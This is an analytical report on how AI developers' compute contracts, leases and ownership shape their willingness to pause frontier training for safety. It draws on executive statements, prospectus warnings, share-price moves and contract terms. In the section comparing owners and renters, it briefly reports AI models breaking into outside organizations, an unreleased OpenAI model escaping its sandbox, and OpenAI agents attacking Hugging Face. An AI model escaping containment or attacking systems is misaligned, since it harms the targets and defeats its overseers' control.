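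Market conditions also made it easy to pause in 2026. Customers were waiting for capacity, so by the cost-of-delay formula, compute commitments should have added little to the cost of a pause, and Anthropic had large cash reserves. A much harder test would be a pause during a glut by a company with little money left and no customers for its spare chips.

The public record is also skewed, because companies have good reason to announce the pauses they make but don't announce the ones executives rejected as too expensive. If compute commitments mostly prevent pauses rather than shorten them, the evidence would be in decisions that outsiders never hear about.

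## What executives and investors say, and how share prices moved

Executives know which pauses their companies considered and rejected, and a few have spoken publicly about the pressure not to slow down. But they also have companies to promote and investors to reassure, so it matters what each speaker gains from a statement. Share prices are a separate source of evidence, because investors risk their own money on their opinion of a delay.

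### Amodei's "many trillions of dollars"

Dario Amodei made the most direct statement about financial pressure in August 2025, when John Collison interviewed him for the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. Collison asked whether the bigger danger was that regulation would slow AI and deprive people of its benefits. In the transcript excerpted in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that he did not want to stop the technology and did not think anyone could, because geopolitical adversaries would keep building it and too much money was involved. He started to say what happens to someone who proposes "even the slightest amount of" something, broke off, and said he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me."

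Amodei's unfinished sentence was almost certainly about slowing down, but he did not mention data centers, leases or contracts. The sum is also too large to be Anthropic's own compute bill, which even more than a year later totaled about $0.9 trillion. He probably meant everyone who profits from rapid growth in AI, including the shareholders of chipmakers and cloud companies, so sunk compute would be only part of the sum.

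The remark also suited him, because it presented the lack of a slowdown as outside his control and made his proposal look like the most anyone could achieve. He suggested accepting economic growth of 9 percent instead of 10 and using the difference as insurance against AI's dangers. The person who posted the excerpt objected that Anthropic had written in 2023 that halting AI progress might become necessary.

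In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," WPXI reports. He cited authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief. He did not repeat the point about capital in that passage. His company had listed its shares eleven days earlier, which gave him good reason not to describe investors' money as an obstacle to safety.

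### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. NDTV reports a similar warning that pausing training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. But Anthropic's list fills 28 percent of its filing, compared with at most 15 percent for SpaceX, based on page counts in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

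Anthropic also warned of the opposite danger, that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that the resulting accidents, regulation or damage to its reputation could hurt the business. A serious accident at another developer could do the same. Managers who believe both warnings expect to lose money if they go too slowly or too fast, and the warnings don't show which loss they think is larger.

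The reported warnings about delay are about rivals and revenue. Anthropic disclosed its take-or-pay contracts separately, and the public record doesn't show whether its managers connect those contracts to the risks of delay when they consider a pause.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. A company selling shares would do this whatever its managers intended. The prospectus may therefore understate how much Anthropic would give up for safety, while an essay addressed to the public and Congress may overstate it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the November announcement came as the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

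### Who mentions compute and who mentions rivals

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. His account, which blames competition, deserves some weight because someone who has already left has less reason to protect the company. But a researcher may never see the compute contracts or hear executives discuss them, and he could easily feel pressure from their cost without knowing its source.

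Suppliers took different sides that month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed predictions of disaster as totally unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Nvidia would lose orders if developers slowed down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called for "deliberate pacing," according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Microsoft risked little revenue as a supplier by taking this position, because Anthropic owes it a minimum payment whether or not Anthropic slows down. Nadella also argued that a handful of companies should not control AI, which suits Microsoft because it sells access to many developers' models.

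Financial analysts were more explicit about compute. In *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote asked who would pay for the infrastructure if the race slowed, since the leases, debt and power commitments would remain. She worried that lenders might not get their money back. Her comments support the financial half of the claim about sunk compute, but she did not predict that developers would refuse to slow down.

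Others, such as Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley, argued that record spending commitments made a slowdown unlikely, according to Reuters. Nowak forecast that AI spending would exceed $1.2 trillion by 2027. The following month, Morgan Stanley agreed to help finance the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, so the bank earns money from the construction its analyst expects to continue. Deutsche Bank also doubted that companies would slow down, but its reason was that their rivals would keep going.

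A commentary in Observer raises the prospect of Anthropic paying for idle computers because of slow adoption by business customers, not a safety pause. The author advises companies on deploying AI and recommends that they spend more on preparing for it.

### Whether a slowdown would help the companies

A coordinated slowdown could ease developers' finances, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) makes a similar point but adds that public evidence does not show that cost pressure motivated the September calls for a slowdown.

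The investor Michael Burry was less cautious, calling the September warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Burry is famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, and he would profit from such remarks if he held similar bets against AI companies. He was partly right, since Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but the company was not short of money. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), on top of its large reserves.

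OpenAI's finances are harder to judge. The same weekend that Sam Altman backed Amodei's call, he ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. A company desperate for relief would not normally give up such a large source of money, though it might if it expected a poor price.

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser and its former AI czar, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic needed no outside reason to slow down. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he calls it "simply good business" to give up some raw power for reliability, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to huge lawsuits. Sacks opposed the regulation the companies were asking for, and his argument makes that regulation look unnecessary. If he is right, a developer that delays a model for safety would recover part of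 the cost of the delay.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in training would not slow growth much, because companies could keep serving customers with current models.

Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some of the start-ups that buy from the two developers. A start-up that has built its product around next year's model has little use for a more reliable version of this year's. Such worries put pressure on a developer whether it owns or rents its chips.

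### AI shares after Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12. AI-related shares fell when American markets opened on Monday. The table compares the early falls that The Straits Times reports with the fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies.

| Company | Main connection to AI | Change | Compared with the Nasdaq 100 (−1.7%) |
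|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom Energy | Power equipment | −8.9% | −7.2 points |
| Lam Research | Machines for making chips | −8% | −6.3 points |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −7.6% | −5.9 points |
| Applied Materials | Machines for making chips | −7% | −5.3 points |
| Micron | Memory chips | −6.7% | −5.0 points |
| AMD | AI chips | −5.6% | −3.9 points |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.5% | −1.8 points |
| Meta and Amazon | Own and build data centers | Just over −1.4% each | About the same |

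The Los Angeles Times gives smaller falls for Nvidia and AMD, of 3 and 4 percent, probably from later in the day.

Shares in companies that sell equipment for new data centers and chip factories fell the most, while shares in Meta and Amazon, two of the largest owners of existing data centers, moved with the market. Investors therefore seem to have worried more about future orders, many of which developers can still avoid, than about idle capacity. The comparison is imperfect because Meta and Amazon have large businesses outside AI and would save money by building less.

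Other news also affected prices that day. Altman had just ruled out a public offering, which helps explain why SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11 percent. Investors were already worried about AI companies' debts and rising borrowing costs.

The share price falls make Amodei's remark about trillions of dollars easier to understand. Shareholders across the supply chain lost money on the first trading day after he proposed an industry-wide slowdown. Most of these shareholders have no direct say in what Anthropic does, but a few suppliers have more influence. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia was negotiating with Anthropic to become a major investor in Anthropic's share offering.

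### Anthropic's shares on November 30

Anthropic's shares were up about 7 percent on the morning Amodei announced the training delay and closed the day 15.9 percent higher, at $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* puts the increase in the company's value at around $190 billion. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost.

Economists would use an event study to test that conclusion. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, usually from 100 or more days of trading. They then calculate how much of its movement on the day of the news the market does not explain:

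**Abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement**

If a share usually moves one and a half times as much as the market, and the market rises 2 percent, the share's expected return is 3 percent. A rise of 15.9 percent would leave an abnormal return of 12.9 percent. To attribute that abnormal return to the news, economists need to know when investors first learned the news and whether anything else important happened at the same time. They also compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily swings, and preferably with the returns after many similar announcements by other companies.

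Anthropic's announcement fails nearly all of these tests. The shares had traded for only six days and had swung enormously. *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (Zoller, 2026) reports a price from before Friday's trading that implies a previous close of about $82.80. On that Friday, the last trading day before the essay appeared, the shares rose 11 percent to close at $91.88.

Investors also had other reasons to buy on November 30. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a forthcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption. OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence the same day, which may have made investors less worried that a rival would use the delay to pull ahead. Besides the delay, Amodei's essay included a proposed law that would make other frontier developers wait too.

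Index funds had to buy as well. *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* (Asianet Newsable) reports that MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that funds tracking all the major indexes could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. About 377 million shares traded on November 30, worth nearly $38 billion at $100 each, so index funds could account for a large part of the trading but probably not most of it. MSCI had announced the date more than a week earlier, which gave other investors time to buy first and push the price up.

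Anthropic had disclosed the delay on October 26, before its shares had a market price, so investors who paid $83 in the offering could already take it into account. The only new information on November 30 was that the delay would last at least six weeks and might be extended.

Even with a perfectly timed announcement, the share price might not have shown the cost of a delay. Suppose a six-week delay postpones all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors value money a year from now at about 10 percent less than money today. The company would lose about 1.1 percent of its value, or roughly $13 billion. Nobody could pick out a loss of that size in the price of a share that had risen 11 percent the trading day before. The cost could be higher if Anthropic permanently lost customers to a rival, but the price might still have risen for the other reasons.

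The rise in the share price makes it unlikely that investors regarded the delay as a disaster. It doesn't show how they would react to a six-month pause, or to a pause at a company with large debts and little cash. Amodei felt in 2025 that trillions of dollars stood in his way, yet he postponed a frontier training run in 2026. His statements are good evidence that he feels the pressure, but neither they nor the share price shows whether he would have chosen a longer delay without it.

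## Companies that own compute compared with companies that rent it

If renting makes it easier to stop paying for compute, developers that rent should find it easier to pause than developers that own their data centers.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the face value of signed contracts for computing power at $730.4 billion for OpenAI, $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $65.2 billion for Meta. Anthropic can't cancel $441.7 billion of its contracts unless a supplier fails badly, and it can cancel part of another $218 billion. OpenAI has no public filing, and its suppliers' documents don't show whether it can cancel $688 billion of its contracts, or 94 percent of its total. It can cancel part of the remaining $42.4 billion, in deals with the cloud company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras.

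The table is current as of the end of November 2026. For companies that own most of their compute, it lists the kind of payment they could stop but not the amount.

| Company | How it holds compute | Could stop paying within three months | Could stop paying within a year | Other income | Restraint in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mostly owns; also rents from SpaceX | Some power and running costs | Also equipment not yet ordered | Advertising, cloud services | Restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon |
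| Meta | Mostly owns; some outside contracts | Some power and running costs | Also equipment not yet ordered | Advertising | Delayed a Muse model, citing safety and security |
| SpaceXAI | Owns clusters; SpaceX also leases chips | Some power and running costs | Also equipment not yet ordered | Rent from Anthropic and Google; rockets and satellite internet | No safety pause reported |
| OpenAI | Contracts and leases | Unknown | Unknown, beyond part of the $42.4 billion | Little outside AI | Stopped some training twice, held its largest run, shelved a release |
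| Anthropic | Contracts, with more leased chips to come | Some short-term compute | Also about $15 billion to SpaceXAI | Little outside AI | Postponed pretraining, withheld Mythos |

The $15 billion figure for Anthropic depends on the dates in its SpaceXAI contract. The last no-cancellation period ends in March 2027. Anthropic could then give 90 days' notice and stop all payments by about the end of June. At $3.1 billion a month, that would save $15.5 billion by the end of November.

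OpenAI and Anthropic, which reported slowing training for safety reasons, rely mostly on contracted capacity. The three companies that own more of their compute reported less restraint. But being able to leave a contract more easily can't explain the difference. Anthropic postponed its run from November to January, before it could have saved any money by giving SpaceXAI notice. OpenAI's stops lasted days or weeks, and most would have ended before a 30-day notice period did. Both companies probably kept paying for nearly all their compute, as an owner would have.

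### Other reasons for the difference

Five companies are too few to settle the question. If two of them had paused for reasons unrelated to whether they owned or rented compute, there would still have been a one in ten chance that they were the two that mostly rent.

Companies that own compute and companies that rent it have both had safety incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at other organizations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, most of them during security tests. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models involved hundreds of agents, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects the August slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI may have paused because it had the worst accident.

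Google may also disclose less. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google reported this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google might never announce a training delay. Its AI spending is also included in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out, so outsiders would struggle to notice a short delay.

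Anthropic has a reason to publicize restraint. Amodei writes that when recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He believes this pushes rivals to adopt the practice. Anthropic would benefit from a reputation for responsible practices even if it owned all its chips.

A developer's position in the race also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI both had models whose hacking abilities worried them, while Meta was behind. The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns* describes a model code-named Avocado that did worse than leading rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. A developer in that position has less reason to think its models are too dangerous to train and is less able to risk falling further behind.

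Meta postponed its Avocado model from March to at least May, although it had committed $600 billion to data centers and expected to spend as much as $135 billion in 2026 alone. Heavy spending on its own compute therefore did not force Meta to release a model it considered weak. But the delay provides little evidence about whether Meta would hold back a strong model, because it would lose more revenue by waiting.

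### The case for owning

A company that owns its chips can reschedule them or rent them out without asking a supplier. In the earlier example, a pause would cost an owner 70 a week if it found a tenant at 90. It would cost 130 a week for a company whose contract forbids resale and whose own customers need only 30 worth of extra capacity.

Google and Meta could also leave chips idle for months and cover the cost from their advertising profits, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has. But as with the gold mines, those profits would also let them keep training and deploying models.

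Owners also gain when old chips keep their value. Oracle claims that customers renewing contracts for four-year-old equipment paid 20 percent more than they originally had, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей*, a Russian report based partly on Bloomberg. Oracle has an interest in making its old equipment sound desirable, but rental prices did rise in 2026. An owner that paused then could have rented out its chips at a higher price, while a renter whose contract was ending had to pay more to keep the same capacity.

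### The case for renting

Renting moves the risk of outdated hardware to the hardware's owner, at least when the contract ends. ServerNews reports that Microsoft plans to leave a 2023 agreement with Oracle that covers Nvidia equipment now considered obsolete. Oracle will have to find another user for the equipment.

A renter may also avoid borrowing on bad terms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI would have had to pay a significant premium to finance its own sites. Lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. They had reason to be cautious, since OpenAI had a reported operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

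But OpenAI's payments still have to support Oracle's investment. All of the roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes from OpenAI. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that, after raising $20 billion in November, Oracle said the contract was fully funded and any report to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong." A supplier that depends so heavily on one customer has good reason to refuse if that customer asks to take its capacity six months late, but it also has reason to make concessions if the customer otherwise couldn't pay.

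Suppliers can also discourage delay through financing. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone for computing capacity. Amazon has no vote and no seat on Anthropic's board, but it could withhold an installment if Anthropic fell behind on capacity.

A long take-or-pay contract can restrict a developer as much as ownership does, and sometimes more. The renter avoids the risk of owning chips that will be worth little in eight years, but it may still owe payments throughout that time.

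### OpenAI's move from building to renting

Comparing one company with itself over time is a better test than comparing different companies, because culture and disclosure habits are less likely to vary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed how they hold compute, in roughly opposite directions.

In 2025, OpenAI staff looked for sites across the United States that could each support a campus of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. When financing proved too expensive, OpenAI turned to partners. It and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and the two reportedly share the risk of cost overruns.

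A company can have much of an owner's flexibility without owning the data center. OpenAI had hoped to make a site in Milam County, Texas, its first self-built data center, but SoftBank wanted to own it. In January 2026 they agreed that SB Energy, in which each invested $500 million, would build and operate the campus while OpenAI controlled the design. OpenAI therefore decides how to group and connect the chips, which largely determines how easily it can move them between training and serving customers.

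OpenAI also gave up several projects in 2026. LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter* reports that OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans for more capacity at Abilene, Texas, and that Microsoft, and perhaps Meta, might take over buildings there. Liberal.gr's *CNBC*, a Greek summary of CNBC's reporting, says that OpenAI considered leasing about half of a 230-megawatt site in Norway but never reached a final agreement, and that Microsoft took the capacity instead. Giving up these plans was easier than leaving a signed lease would have been, and in both places another large company was interested in the space.

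OpenAI still expects to use the Norwegian site through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It said this was cheaper because the spending would count toward its existing commitments, which include $250 billion for Azure. This is a rare documented case of a compute commitment changing a developer's decision, though the decision was about where to get capacity, not whether to train a model.

*OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the Ohio deal as confirming OpenAI's move from building data centers to renting them. The lease runs for 20 years, so even as a renter OpenAI can't easily exit, and it will owe rent on the campus long after its first chips are obsolete.

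OpenAI's 2026 pauses all came after it had turned to renting, but this is weak evidence that renting made them possible. OpenAI owned no data center when it gave up on building its own, so there is no earlier period of ownership to compare them with. Its models also became more dangerous, and the Hugging Face attack gave it a new reason to pause.

The people in charge of OpenAI's data centers also changed. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that OpenAI had divided the chief's job among three executives before he left. As with takeovers, new managers may find it easier to drop a plan they did not make. If OpenAI becomes more willing to leave capacity unused, the change in managers could be the reason.

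### Anthropic's move toward leased chips

Anthropic has moved from relying on cloud companies alone toward dedicated data centers and chips it leases directly, CNA reports. This gives it more control over the machines but commits it to fixed rent.

Anthropic's delay from November to January came too early to show whether the fixed rent shortens pauses, because much of the leased Broadcom equipment will not arrive until 2027. A fair test would need a similar safety problem later, with similar cash reserves, rental prices and pressure from rivals.

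More control over the machines might also help Anthropic finish safety work such as setting up the restricted clusters that Mathur describes. A developer with its own dedicated site can presumably change the network and access rules more freely than one that shares a cloud company's building. But such a cluster would be harder to rent out during a pause, since the restrictions are meant to keep outsiders away.

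No developer has yet paused training or deployment under one set of terms for its compute, changed those terms, and then faced a similar problem again. Until one does, we can learn from the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly how companies choose their compute, and much less about how that choice affects their willingness to pause.

### Contract terms that leave room for delay

Developers can negotiate for more freedom to delay, but somebody has to pay for it.

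Staggered start dates keep the customer's bill small at first, so an early pause leaves less capacity idle. The supplier bears much of the cost, because it must finance equipment before it receives the full rent. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced fee in May and June while it was still adding capacity. Anthropic's contract with Nscale also ties payment to delivery. These terms protect a customer if chips arrive late, but the customer may still have to accept working chips when its own training is late.

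A deferral right would let a customer start renting late if it still rents for the full term. Suppose a supplier expects $20 million a month for five years, and the customer starts two months late. At 9 percent annual interest, the delay reduces the present value of the supplier's income by about $14 million, much less than the $40 million rent for those two months. The customer could pay a fee of $14 million, plus something for the lower value of the chips when the contract ends. The fee could be smaller if the supplier found another user for the two months.

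The supplier would worry that customers might use a right to defer whenever demand was weak, which is when the chips would be hardest to rent to anyone else. It might charge less for a right that applied only after an outside evaluator had found a safety problem. The reported terms of Anthropic's contracts include neither kind of deferral right.

Anthropic can postpone some lease payments, though not the capacity itself, by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom. This financing is most expensive when Anthropic's revenue is weak, because missing the revenue conditions raises the interest rate and lets the notes convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price, as UA.News reports. At that discount, $1 billion of notes would convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion, and existing shareholders would bear the difference.

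A notice period saves money only if it is shorter than the pause. In a six-week pause, Anthropic's 90-day right to leave SpaceXAI would save nothing, but 30 days' notice would avoid 12 days of payments, and 14 days' notice would avoid 28. Shorter notice gives the supplier less time to find a new customer, and it will usually charge for that risk, as sellers of short-term compute do. In exchange for its right to leave, Anthropic also gives SpaceXAI the same right. A right that only the developer could use would be worth more to it and would probably cost more.

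Permission to sublet suits short pauses better, because the developer can get its chips back afterward. Data center tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing, according to AIStockWire. In Norway, for example, Microsoft rents capacity from Nscale that OpenAI plans to use through Azure. If the new user pays less rent than the developer does, the developer covers the difference. The supplier may lose a customer it could have served directly, and it will want a say in who uses its machines. A developer would do well to agree with the supplier on acceptable users in advance, since a six-week pause leaves little time to negotiate.

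A company can hold cash reserves without a supplier's consent, and they are equally useful to owners and renters. Shareholders bear the cost, because money kept in the bank usually earns less than it could elsewhere. Mowshowitz puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5 percent. If Anthropic's cash earned 4 percent, keeping $10 billion in reserve instead of repaying such debt would cost about $450 million a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, but this includes bank credit lines, which are less dependable than cash because lenders often attach conditions. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but aimed to spend about $600 billion by 2030, so its reserves will give it room to pause only if it doesn't commit them all to more compute.
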